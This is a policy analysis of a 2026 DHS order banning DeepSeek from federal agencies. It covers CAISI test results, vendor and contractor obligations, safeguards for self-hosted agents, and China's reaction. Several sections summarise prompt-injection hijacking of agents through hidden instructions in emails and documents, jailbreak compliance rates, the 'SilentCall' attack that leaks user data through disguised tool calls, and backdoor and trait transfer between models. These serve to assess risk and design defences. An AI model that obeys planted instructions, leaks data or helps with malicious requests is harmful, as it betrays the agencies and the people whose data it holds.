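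CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaks are a smaller problem for an agency than hijacking, because the user has to want to misuse the model. They matter if the agency offers a chatbot to the public. Banning DeepSeek from agencies doesn't stop a criminal from downloading it for help with phishing.

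CAISI tested downloaded model weights rather than DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The hijacking result therefore applies directly to self-hosted models, unlike the iPhone app study that DHS cited.

CAISI's second evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine tests of ability, but gives no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, though about eight months behind the leading American models. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5, 60% for Opus 4.6 and 41% for GPT-5.4 mini. On a set of hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

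In 2025 CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but in the 2026 evaluation DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Like cost, resistance to hijacking could also have changed between versions, so the 12-fold figure is weak evidence of how V4 would perform.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 16 days before the DHS order, provides slightly better evidence on V4. It covers hijacking tests on several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4. CAISI hid attacks in the invented emails, calendars and documents that the agents worked with, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task. None succeeded against GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The text gives no percentage for V4, but this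 suggests that V4 still resists hijacking less well than GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 is also Chinese and open-weight, those traits alone don't explain V4's weakness, and DeepSeek's training probably does.

### Criticism of the NIST evaluations

Hartford calls the 2025 evaluation a "hit piece" and complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with open models such as Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. This is only partly fair, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, though one such model is too few to show what is normal. Hartford also says CAISI blurred the difference between the hosted service and local use when it counted downloads as a security concern. That objection applies to the privacy risk but not to hijacking, which works just as well on a self-hosted agent.

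Critics also object to CAISI's private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that some of them think such tests favour closed models because developers of open ones can't prepare for them. But private tests are meant to prevent preparation, because a high score would mean less if developers could train on the questions. CAISI also says it committed to its set of tests in 2026 before seeing the results.

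The political tone of CAISI's first evaluation is a reason to want someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", while CAISI itself called the results preliminary, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes.

Another problem is that the headline hijacking figure is only a ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and an agency would plan differently for each. In the 2026 tests, CAISI also left the American companies' extra safeguards on, including filters outside the model, but ran the Chinese models without additional safeguards. This reasonably reflects what a customer gets from each, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. An agency that self-hosts can add its own filters.

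Agents built on American models can also be hijacked. In a public contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Weak safeguards against misuse are also common among Chinese models. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software attacks in ten tests, and CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. In any case, someone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

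### Limiting what a self-hosted agent can do

A model that resists hijacking better will probably hold out longer, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, using invented figures, that each malicious email succeeds 3% of the time against one agent and 36% of the time against another, a 12-fold difference. After five such emails, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 14% for the stronger agent and 89% for the weaker. After 20, the chances are 46% and almost 100%. An agency that receives email from the public therefore needs protection outside the model, whichever model it uses.

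| Safeguard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's outgoing connections, except to a short approved list | Stops an agent from sending files to an attacker's website | The agent may leak data through an approved route, such as email |
| Give the agent only the files and tools that each task needs | Limits what a hijacked or backdoored agent can reach | The agent can still misuse those files |
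| Require a person to approve emails, payments and deletions | Gives an official the chance to stop a bad command | Officials may approve requests out of habit |
| Check and log every tool call in separate software | Can reveal an extra call that the final answer hides, as in *SilentCall* | An attacker may disguise the call as normal work |
| Use a second model to filter prompts and answers, as Hartford advises | Blocks many known attacks | New attacks may get through |

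Filters have a mixed record. *SilentCall* describes a 2026 attack in which keywords made agents leak users' data through what looked like ordinary document searches, and two widely available filtering tools failed to stop it. CAISI advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that blocks known attacks may fail against new ones. The most dependable protection is to separate the capabilities a hijacker needs, for example by not giving an agent that reads email from strangers both access to confidential files and a way to send them out.

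Many agency tasks don't need an agent. If the benefits office runs DeepSeek without tools on a machine with no internet connection, and uses it only to summarise notes, a backdoor or hidden instruction can corrupt a summary but cannot send the notes anywhere. An official would still have to check the summary against the notes.

CAISI, a civilian agency, has itself hosted DeepSeek's V4 on cloud servers. The order as Bot Mutiny quotes it includes no exemption for testing. Unless its machines fall outside the order, CAISI would seem to need an exception from CISA to keep measuring how easily attackers can hijack DeepSeek's models.

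## Which other companies' products does the order reach?

DHS ordered agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" along with DeepSeek's own. A benefits office could lose an American company's search tool or coding assistant even if none of its staff ever opened DeepSeek's app. The number of products covered depends on what "implementations" means, which DHS did not define, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Neither DHS nor CISA appears to have published guidance defining it.

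### A narrow reading and a broad one

On a narrow reading, the order covers other companies' products that run DeepSeek, either by calling its hosted service or by using its weights to compute answers. On a broad reading, it covers anything a company made with DeepSeek's help, including a payroll program with no AI in it if a programmer had DeepSeek write part of the code.

The wording partly supports both readings. In computing, an implementation is usually working software that puts a design into practice, or one particular installation of a system. A DeepSeek model on a vendor's server fits both meanings, which favours the narrow reading. The Korea Times seems to have understood the order this way, since its summary refers to third-party products "using" DeepSeek implementations. But DHS wrote "developed using", which favours the broader reading because "developed" describes how a company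 made a product rather than what the product contains.

Earlier bans are easier to apply than the broad reading of the DeepSeek order, because officials can check who made or supplied the software, or what is in it, without having to find out how every product was written. DHS's 2017 directive against Kaspersky expressly excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, but the purchasing rule that followed covered products that include Kaspersky software. The intelligence director's Acronis order, as quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, required agencies to remove articles "provided by Acronis". The Governor of Virginia's 2025 *EO 46* covers the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek". The ban for intelligence agencies covers the DeepSeek application and any successor, including on systems that contractors operate, according to ETO AGORA, a database of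 AI laws.

The narrow reading is much more plausible. It matches the dangers DHS described, which mostly arise when a DeepSeek model or app is running. DHS also wanted the products removed immediately, and no agency could quickly find out which of its software DeepSeek had helped to write. Still, a cautious contractor can't rule out the broad reading, and the two give different results for several common products:

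| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading | DHS's stated risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company sells access to DeepSeek's weights | Covered | Covered | Flaws in the model |
| A search product runs a modified DeepSeek model on US servers | Covered | Covered | Flaws in the model that the changes did not remove |
| A company trains a Llama or Qwen model on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not covered | Covered | Flaws that the new model learned from the answers |
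| A developer uses DeepSeek's published architecture for its own model | Not covered | Arguable | None from the design itself |
| A programmer uses DeepSeek to write part of an ordinary program | Not covered | Covered | Insecure code, and possibly source code sent to China |
| A gateway may send a request to DeepSeek unasked | Covered while DeepSeek is a possible route | Covered | Every data risk if DeepSeek is the host, otherwise only flaws in the model |

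### Cloud companies and modified models

Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from their own data centres within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Of DHS's reasons, only the claim about flaws in the models applied to an agency that used R1 through either company.

The order probably covers this case even without the phrase about third parties, because the weights are DeepSeek's own product no matter who runs them. It is less clear how much the agency must remove. A cloud service may offer dozens of models, and canceling the whole service over one of them would make little sense. Blocking the DeepSeek models should be enough, though the passages Bot Mutiny quotes don't address this.

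In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions censored in China. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts about them, and trained R1 further on factual answers. Perplexity ran the resulting model outside China.

This kind of training adjusts existing weights and leaves most of what the model learned in place. Perplexity was trying to remove censorship, not find a backdoor, so one could well survive. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, DHS doesn't say how much modification would make a model no longer DeepSeek's, though a vendor might argue that heavy modification does. On either reading, it is safer to assume that a model built from DeepSeek's weights is still covered.

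### Models trained on DeepSeek's answers

A developer can also train another model to imitate DeepSeek. The developer gives DeepSeek a large set of questions, saves its worked answers, and trains the second model to predict them. The second model gains some of DeepSeek's skills without using any of its weights.

DeepSeek made its own distilled variants of R1 this way, training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples. Those variants are DeepSeek products, so the order covers them directly. Models that other companies trained are a harder case. In 2025, the American chip company Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models by training Meta's Llama partly on R1's answers. Nvidia's models don't run DeepSeek, so the narrow reading leaves them out, but the broad reading covers them because Nvidia used DeepSeek to develop them.

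The data risks DHS cited don't arise when another company trains its own model on DeepSeek's output, but flaws can carry over to the new model, as CrowdStrike's results for a distilled R1 suggest. For example, if DeepSeek's sample programs fail to check passwords, the new model may learn to leave out the check too.

A hidden backdoor is less likely to carry over, because a developer who didn't know the trigger would probably never include it in the questions. A trait can sometimes pass between models through data that doesn't mention it, though. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. But this worked only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights, and Llama and R1 did not.

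The broad reading also has no obvious limit. If another company trained a model on the answers of Nvidia's model, DeepSeek would have contributed a little to that one too. People have also posted DeepSeek's answers all over the web since early 2025, and AI companies train on web pages. The broad reading could therefore cover nearly every recent American model, which DHS is very unlikely to have intended.

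### DeepSeek's designs and software

DeepSeek publishes papers that explain its models' architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. One of its best-known ideas, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs for a long text. A model normally stores two sets of numbers for each fragment of text it has processed, so that it can refer back to that fragment later. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version of these numbers and reconstructs what it needs. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model used 93% less memory to store them than its earlier 67-billion-weight model.

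The Chinese company Moonshot used an architecture very close to DeepSeek V3's for Kimi K2, and France's Mistral did the same for Mistral Large 3, but both companies trained their own weights. An architecture can't send a prompt to China or contain a trained backdoor, so adopting one brings none of DHS's stated risks. Moonshot's download, however, also included Python files that DeepSeek had written for the calculations. A programmer would call those files an implementation, so the order's wording fits this case rather well even though the danger is slight.

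DeepSeek also releases software other than models. In October 2026 it published DeepInfer, an open-source tool for running models (Wright, 2026, *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*). If an American host used DeepInfer to run an American model, its product would contain DeepSeek's code but no DeepSeek model. The popular program vLLM already has optional components from DeepSeek that speed up certain calculations. Like any code, this code could contain flaws, but reviewers can read it line by line, which they can't usefully do with a model's billions of weights. The order's ban on DeepSeek's own products might apply to such code on either reading.

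An ordinary program that DeepSeek helped write can run without DeepSeek. If DeepSeek wrote an insecure login page, the agency would do better to review and repair the page than to delete the program. A programmer who used DeepSeek's hosted service would also have sent it the surrounding code, perhaps including passwords. Deleting the program would not get that code back, but changing the passwords would make the old ones useless.

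### Gateways that choose a model

A gateway passes each customer request to one of many models or hosts. Companies use gateways such as OpenRouter to change models without rewriting their software and to keep getting answers when one host is overloaded.

A gateway may choose both the model and the company that runs it for the customer. It may, for instance, pick the cheapest model that can handle the question, and DeepSeek's low prices make it a strong candidate. The choice of host matters more for privacy, because if a vendor selects DeepSeek V4 and expects an American host, the gateway could send some requests to DeepSeek's servers in China.

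Testing a product may not reveal that it occasionally sends requests to DeepSeek. Suppose a gateway randomly sends one request in 200 to DeepSeek. If an agency makes 100 test requests, there is a 61% chance that none of them goes to DeepSeek (0.995¹⁰⁰). The agency would need about 600 requests for a 95% chance that at least one does. Real gateways are harder to test because they tend to use backup routes when the usual host is busy, and the agency might run all its tests when demand is low.

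A vendor can usually keep DeepSeek out of its product simply by giving the gateway a list of permitted models and hosts and having it reject everything else. The gateway's logs should show which model and host handled each request. An agency that buys the product normally can't see those settings or logs, so it should have the vendor promise in the contract to keep DeepSeek off the list.

### Finding DeepSeek inside a product

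Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge", and the government had little earlier information to work from. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that White House staff informally asked a number of agencies whether they used DeepSeek after it became popular in 2025, but that nothing significant came of this.

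To find out which products use DeepSeek's models, an agency might begin with a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. These lists were designed for ordinary code, so they may include the program that runs a model but not the model itself, although newer formats have a place for it. If the model runs on the vendor's server, it may not appear in the list for the software on the agency's computers. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, but a typical entry, such as "summarises case notes", doesn't identify the model.

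If the agency has the model files, it can search them for DeepSeek's name, but the results can be misleading. Kimi K2's settings file lists its architecture as "DeepseekV3", so a search would flag it even though DeepSeek did not train it. The same search could miss DeepSeek's own distilled version of Llama, whose settings file names only Llama's architecture, particularly if someone had renamed the folder. Comparing the weights with those of known models is more reliable when a vendor has only adjusted an existing model's weights.

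The agency's network logs won't show a vendor's own calls to DeepSeek. Asking the chatbot which model it uses is also unreliable, because vendors commonly train or instruct a model to use the product's name, and models can be wrong about themselves. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it often identified itself as ChatGPT.

Outsiders can sometimes find better clues to which model a product uses. Many programming interfaces report how many fragments they split a text into, and each family of models splits text differently. An investigator can send several unusual strings and compare the counts with DeepSeek's. But a vendor can hide the counts, and the test would miss a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, because it still splits text as Llama does. In March 2026, a user of the American coding tool Cursor noticed an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the traffic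 of Cursor's new model, Composer 2. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi. If the identifier had been a random code, customers might have taken much longer to find out.

Because outside tests are uncertain, the agency mostly depends on the vendor's answers. It should ask which models the product can call, which earlier models those were built from, and who runs the servers. It should also require notice before any of this changes, because a vendor can replace a hosted model quickly. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, issued an AI purchasing policy that officials can use immediately in new contracts. The policy isn't specific to DeepSeek, but a new AI contract is a natural place to ask these questions.

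### What contractors must do

Exclusion orders under FASCSA restrict contractors as well as agencies, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains. They do so mainly through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The clause prohibits a contractor from supplying a banned product, or using one to perform the contract. Its main duties are these:

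1. **Search.** The contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's contractor database, for new FASCSA orders at least every three months. If an order could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used a banned product.
2. **Report.** If it finds one, it has three business days to tell the contracting office. Within ten more business days it must describe what it has done to limit the problem and prevent another.
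3. **Replace.** On contracts that many agencies buy from, it must promptly remove the product once the contracting officer notifies it.
4. **Seek a waiver.** It can ask to keep a product by giving a compelling justification and any measures that would reduce the risk. This is separate from the exception that an agency requests from CISA.

The duty to search has a large gap, because a reasonable inquiry covers information the contractor already has and doesn't require an audit. Suppose a contractor sells an agency a document tool whose supplier has never disclosed the underlying model. The contractor could search its records honestly, find no mention of DeepSeek and meet its duty even while the tool sends drafts to China. The clause also applies to subcontractors, but that helps only if one of them knows about the model and reports it.

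An order doesn't automatically change every existing contract. According to Inside Government Contracts, contractors in the Acronis case had to stop supplying the company's products when they signed a new contract or agreed to a modification. A contractor may still have to report a banned product before anyone modifies its contract. Bot Mutiny's account mentions no SAM.gov entry for DeepSeek, but a contracting officer can also add an order directly to a contract.

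The word "use" is harder to interpret. A National Law Review article on the Acronis order warns that contractors can only speculate about which uses the clause prohibits and whether they must report them. A consultant who runs an agency's interviews through a DeepSeek transcription tool has very likely used it to perform the contract, even if the agency receives only a written report. A contractor whose human resources office uses the same tool for job interviews probably hasn't. The answer is less clear for a programmer who asks DeepSeek one general question while working on government software.

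The order's reach is also uncertain because, according to Bot Mutiny, the phrase about third-party products appears in the command to remove products but not in the command to stop buying them. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy an American product that runs DeepSeek and then have to remove it at once. DHS surely didn't want that, but a contractor could argue that the clause doesn't prohibit selling a product that DHS only told agencies to remove. That argument would be risky, since the agency would still have to get rid of the product.

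The government reorganised these rules in 2025 during a general rewrite of the regulation. The Treasury Department's *TREASURY RFO Deviation Part 40* describes a new provision, 52.240-90, that combines several security statements bidders used to make separately. A companion clause, 52.240-91, combines the prohibitions, including those under FASCSA. Agencies adopted the rewrite through their own temporary changes to the rules, so a contractor may have the old clause in one contract and the new one in another.

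Small suppliers aren't exempt. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (February 2025) predicted that a future DeepSeek ban might cover commercial products and very small purchases. The FASCSA clause does apply to commercial products and low-value contracts, so a two-person software company may have to interpret "implementations" without a lawyer on staff.

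Many contractors will probably act as if the broad reading were correct, at least for AI products. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to win a federal contract can owe three times the government's losses, while replacing one model with another is often cheap. Few will want to argue publicly about the definition either. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the Anthropic decision could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Defense Department, and a small vendor would have similar reasons to avoid a public dispute with DHS.

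## Why ban one company, and why in every form?

The DeepSeek order does not cover Qwen, from Alibaba, or Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot, so a vendor that drops DeepSeek to keep a federal customer can switch to either one. If the vendor uses a Kimi service hosted in China, the agency's drafts still go to a server whose contents Chinese officials can demand. If it runs Kimi's weights on a server in Virginia, the agency still relies on a model that a Chinese company trained and nobody can fully check.

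DHS's reasons also apply to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, so they seem to support a broader ban than one on DeepSeek alone. Yet they don't seem sufficient to justify a ban that covers self-hosting, since an agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own server could object that its data never went to China.

### Why only DeepSeek?

Most of DHS's claims about DeepSeek would also be true of Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer. Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese laws, and its chatbot also collects account details and prompts. The sentence about malware and other flaws would apply to almost any AI model, Chinese or American. Only the claim about the iPhone app depends on faults specific to DeepSeek. Johnson points out that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer in the order, though Moonshot and Alibaba have also worried security officials.

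DHS could have made a stronger case against DeepSeek in particular. South Korea's privacy commission had found that the company passed users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without telling them, and Wiz had found that anyone could access DeepSeek's chat database. DHS mentions neither finding in the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes.

One possible reply is that FASCSA works supplier by supplier. According to Inside Government Contracts, an agency or an outsider can refer a particular product, service or supplier to FASC, and a referral about DeepSeek would naturally lead to an order about DeepSeek. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* notes that the law grew out of the Kaspersky directive. That directive and the Acronis order each targeted one company.

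This explains the form of the DeepSeek order, but not why Alibaba and Moonshot have no orders of their own. FASCSA doesn't limit FASC to one Chinese AI company. In 2018, Congress used a single law to restrict federal purchases of equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese manufacturers.

FASC may have already started on the others, but outsiders can't tell. Its notices to suppliers are confidential, and DHS took 87 days to file the DeepSeek order for publication. With the same delay, an order signed in mid-September would still be unpublished in early December.

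Another possible reason to single out DeepSeek is that federal employees were most likely to have it, because it was the best-known Chinese chatbot. That justified starting with DeepSeek in early 2025, when its app topped Apple's US chart, but the argument is weaker now. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) cites CNBC figures showing that, since February 2026, Chinese models have handled over 30% of the text US companies process through the gateway OpenRouter each week, with a peak of 46%. These figures combine all Chinese models and don't measure government use, but they suggest that a vendor looking for a cheap replacement would readily consider another Chinese model.

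No official appears to have given either of these explanations publicly. Johnson quotes none, although CyberScoop asked both DHS and CISA for further details.

DHS could also argue that it doesn't have to remove every danger at once. That is reasonable as long as agencies and vendors don't move to an equally risky product. Suppose ten vendors each send the same amount of agency text to DeepSeek's servers. If six switch to American models after the ban and four switch to another service in China, the ban has removed 60% of the exposure.

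A rule based on the risk would avoid this problem. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would have FASC list AI from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would generally bar agencies from using it. India's finance ministry went further in January 2025, telling staff to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, off office devices. A rule against services that store prompts in China would fit DHS's argument about data most closely, since it would cover use of Kimi's Chinese servers but not a copy of the model running on an agency's own machine.

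DHS probably couldn't adopt a list of Chinese companies under FASCSA without evidence about each one, because the statute forbids orders based solely on foreign ownership. This is the best argument for banning one supplier at a time, though the evidence DHS published about DeepSeek itself is thin.

### Why ban models that agencies run themselves?

When the benefits office summarises case notes by running DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine, DeepSeek receives no data that China's access laws could force it to hand over. The only DHS concern that still applies is that the model itself might have a flaw.

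The most persuasive reply is that nobody can check the model well enough. Current detectors might miss a backdoor, so an agency has to base its decision partly on how much it trusts the developer. A developer that Chinese intelligence can pressure deserves less trust. This argument is fairly strong for an agent that can read files and send email, but much weaker for a chatbot with no tools or internet connection.

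The backdoor argument also applies to other Chinese models, but the order names only DeepSeek. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi either, and an agency that deletes DeepSeek's weights may well download one of those instead. The stronger the argument is for banning DeepSeek's weights, the harder it is to explain why the other Chinese weights are still allowed.

A more practical reason for a complete ban is that it is easier to enforce. The order applies to 102 agencies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Under a complete ban, an inspector who finds DeepSeek's files only has to check whether the agency has an exception. If isolated copies were allowed, the inspector would also have to check the machine's connections, the model's tools and the permissions on its files, and do so again whenever someone changed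 the system.

The more isolated copies agencies ran, the greater the chance that someone would connect one to a network by mistake. If they ran 50 copies, and each had a 2% chance per year of such a mistake, the chance of at least one in a year would be 64%. A leak would also require a backdoor or an attacker, and some data within the model's reach.

A complete ban is not that easy to enforce either. It simplifies what inspectors have to check, but they still have to find the model.

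Cost is the other practical argument. If an American model does the same job for a similar price, an agency loses little by giving up DeepSeek, and even a small risk may justify the ban. Zhang, writing for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, as saying the ban would "substantially" raise what agencies and contractors pay for AI, but the article gives no estimate.

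Ma's argument applies mostly to the hosted service, where DeepSeek charges low prices. It lowered usage costs again with a new version of V4.1-Flash a few days before the ban became public. An agency that hosts the weights itself pays for chips and electricity instead, so switching to an American open-weight model of similar size and design might reduce quality but would cost about the same to run. The ban is therefore likely to affect spending most where agencies would use servers in China, which is also where DHS has its best security argument.

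ChinaTechNews reports that no public disclosure shows agencies using DeepSeek in working systems before the order. If few agencies used it, removing it will take little work but will also reduce risk only slightly.

Research is the clearest case where an agency can't use another model instead. An agency that wants to know how easily attackers can hijack DeepSeek V4 has to run it, and federal agencies have good reason to study a model that criminals and foreign governments can download.

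### Two narrower rules

DHS could have banned only DeepSeek's hosted service, with agencies deleting the app, blocking DeepSeek's addresses and requiring vendors to promise that no requests go to its servers. This would have dealt with every risk that depends on DeepSeek receiving the data. But agencies could still have used DeepSeek models that write insecure code or follow an attacker's instructions, so they would have needed the same precautions as with other AI models, and perhaps stricter ones.

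The Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket comes close to this. It covers DeepSeek's application and successor services, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers. Agencies using an exception would have to document how they were reducing the risk.

A more cautious rule would also ban ordinary self-hosting but allow approved copies on isolated machines. It might work like this:

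1. CISA publishes the checksum of each approved model file, and agencies load only files that match.
2. The agency runs the model on a machine with no outside connection and gives it no tools.
3. An official checks each answer before acting on it, and a programmer reviews any code before it runs elsewhere.
4. CISA approves each new version separately, since a test of V4 says little about V5.

Most of the protection would come from the isolation. Approval could catch known weaknesses and malicious code in the files, but CISA could not certify that a model had no backdoor. Under this rule, the benefits office could use DeepSeek to summarise notes but not to sort incoming email or update case files. It would lose many of the more valuable uses of AI, but the risk would be much lower.

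The order allows something similar in individual cases, because an agency requesting an exception can propose other safeguards, and isolation is an obvious one. But the 60-day deadline makes such exceptions a poor substitute for a general rule, and the passages Bot Mutiny quotes include no procedure for an agency that first needs DeepSeek in 2027.

### Where other governments drew the line

Most earlier bans targeted the app or website. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's technology blog, compiled the first American restrictions in February 2025, and The Daily Star's *DeepSeek ban*, which relies on Reuters, reports the Commerce Department's. Few of the rules mention weights, so the last column below is an interpretation of each rule's wording.

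| Who | When | What the rule covers | Downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Downloading, installing or using the model "in any capacity", at work or privately | Yes |
| Pentagon | 28 January 2025 | Access to DeepSeek from Pentagon networks | No |
| US House of Representatives | About 30 January 2025 | Installing DeepSeek on House devices, or using it for official work | Probably |
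| NASA | 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek "products and services" with NASA data or on government devices | Probably |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | AI applications affiliated with China, on state devices | Probably not |
| New York | 10 February 2025 | DeepSeek's app on state devices and networks | No |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | DeepSeek's app and any other application it developed | Doubtful |
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | DeepSeek's apps, desktop apps and websites | No |
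| Congress, for national security systems on the intelligence side | December 2025 | The DeepSeek application and any successor | Doubtful |
| Taiwan | From 31 January 2025 | Government use of DeepSeek's AI service | Unclear |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" on government systems | Probably |
| Czech cybersecurity agency | July 2025 | DeepSeek's products and web services, including its programming interface | No, under certain conditions |

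These governments were mostly reacting to an app that had suddenly appeared on employees' phones. Taiwan's digital ministry, for example, warned that DeepSeek's service sent data across borders and could leak information. The Governor of Virginia barred anyone from using DeepSeek's applications over the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors on their own phones. A network ban makes sense for an app that connects to servers in China, but it doesn't affect a model already on a laptop.

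The narrow wording is not good evidence that these governments considered self-hosted models safe, because many of their officials probably hadn't thought about weights. The Navy's broad wording is no better evidence for the opposite view, since the Navy acted four days after R1's release, which was hardly enough time to test the model for backdoors. It cited security and ethical concerns about the model's "origin and usage".

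The Czech agency's warning is more useful because it directly addressed local use, exempting DeepSeek's open-source models if their code was open to inspection and they ran locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. The agency had much the same worry as DHS about data reaching the Chinese state but still thought local use called for a different rule. The warning didn't prove that such models have no hidden flaws, but it showed that a government can write this exemption in one sentence.

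Of the rules in the table, only the DHS order has wording about third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording makes it unusually broad, even compared with bans that probably cover the weights.

### China's response

The Chinese government objected on 20 October, the day after the ban became public. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning promised to "resolutely safeguard" Chinese companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce issued a longer statement that evening, reproduced most fully in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry called the ban discriminatory, accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, and asked it to revoke the restrictions.

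The ministry complains that the ban discriminates against Chinese companies compared with all others, which is different from the objection that DHS left out Moonshot and Alibaba. Extending the ban to Moonshot would make matters worse from Beijing's point of view. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) obscures this difference by describing the order as a ban on AI products from "Chinese companies", although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

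The ministry said little in response to the security reasons themselves. It cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law as evidence that the country protects privacy, but the Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to help the police and state security. The ministry added that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. South Korea's findings contradict that in DeepSeek's case, at least for early 2025.

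The ministry also threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests, but didn't say whether the DeepSeek ban qualified. On 17 November it made a firmer threat of countermeasures over new American limits on remote access to advanced AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that this threat came days before a meeting between presidents Trump and Xi. The ministry's remarks in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) don't mention DeepSeek, so the November threat shouldn't be treated as retaliation for the ban.

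Chan reports that China had also proposed export restrictions on certain advanced AI models in mid-October. The proposal came the week before the ban became public, so it is unlikely to have been a response to the ban either.

DeepSeek itself doesn't appear to have replied.

### Was the ban political?

An earlier decision about DeepSeek gives some support to Beijing's charge that Washington politicises technology. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to listed companies. An interagency committee had approved the additions in 2025, but the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with China, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

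If the report is right, diplomacy led the United States to treat DeepSeek more favourably. DHS dated its order 37 days after that report. The two measures also address different dangers, since the Entity List controls what DeepSeek can buy and the DHS order controls what runs on agencies' computers. An administration could sincerely think the second danger more urgent, or easier to address without a diplomatic dispute.

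The timing of publication is no more conclusive. The public learned of the ban about a month before Trump and Xi were due to meet, which might suggest that someone delayed its release because of the summit. But the intelligence director's order against Acronis also went unpublished for more than two months, with no China summit at stake.

Ma sees the ban as part of a coordinated American campaign against Chinese open models. He told Zhang that Washington is fighting distillation, building its own open models, and using procurement bans to make Chinese models riskier for companies to use. These policies do coexist, but Ma offers no document or official statement showing that DHS banned DeepSeek to support the other two.

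Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, would be the most plausible commercial motive. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" (fragments of text) from American models. According to the advisory, a company sends large numbers of questions through resellers that hide where the requests come from, or through premium subscriptions that many developers share. It saves the answers for training, including the reasoning steps where it can get them. When an American company blocks one route, software switches to another.

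The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to evading regional restrictions, breaking the terms of use and copying at this scale, and they warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Their three immediate recommendations are that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another. Beijing has dismissed the accusations.

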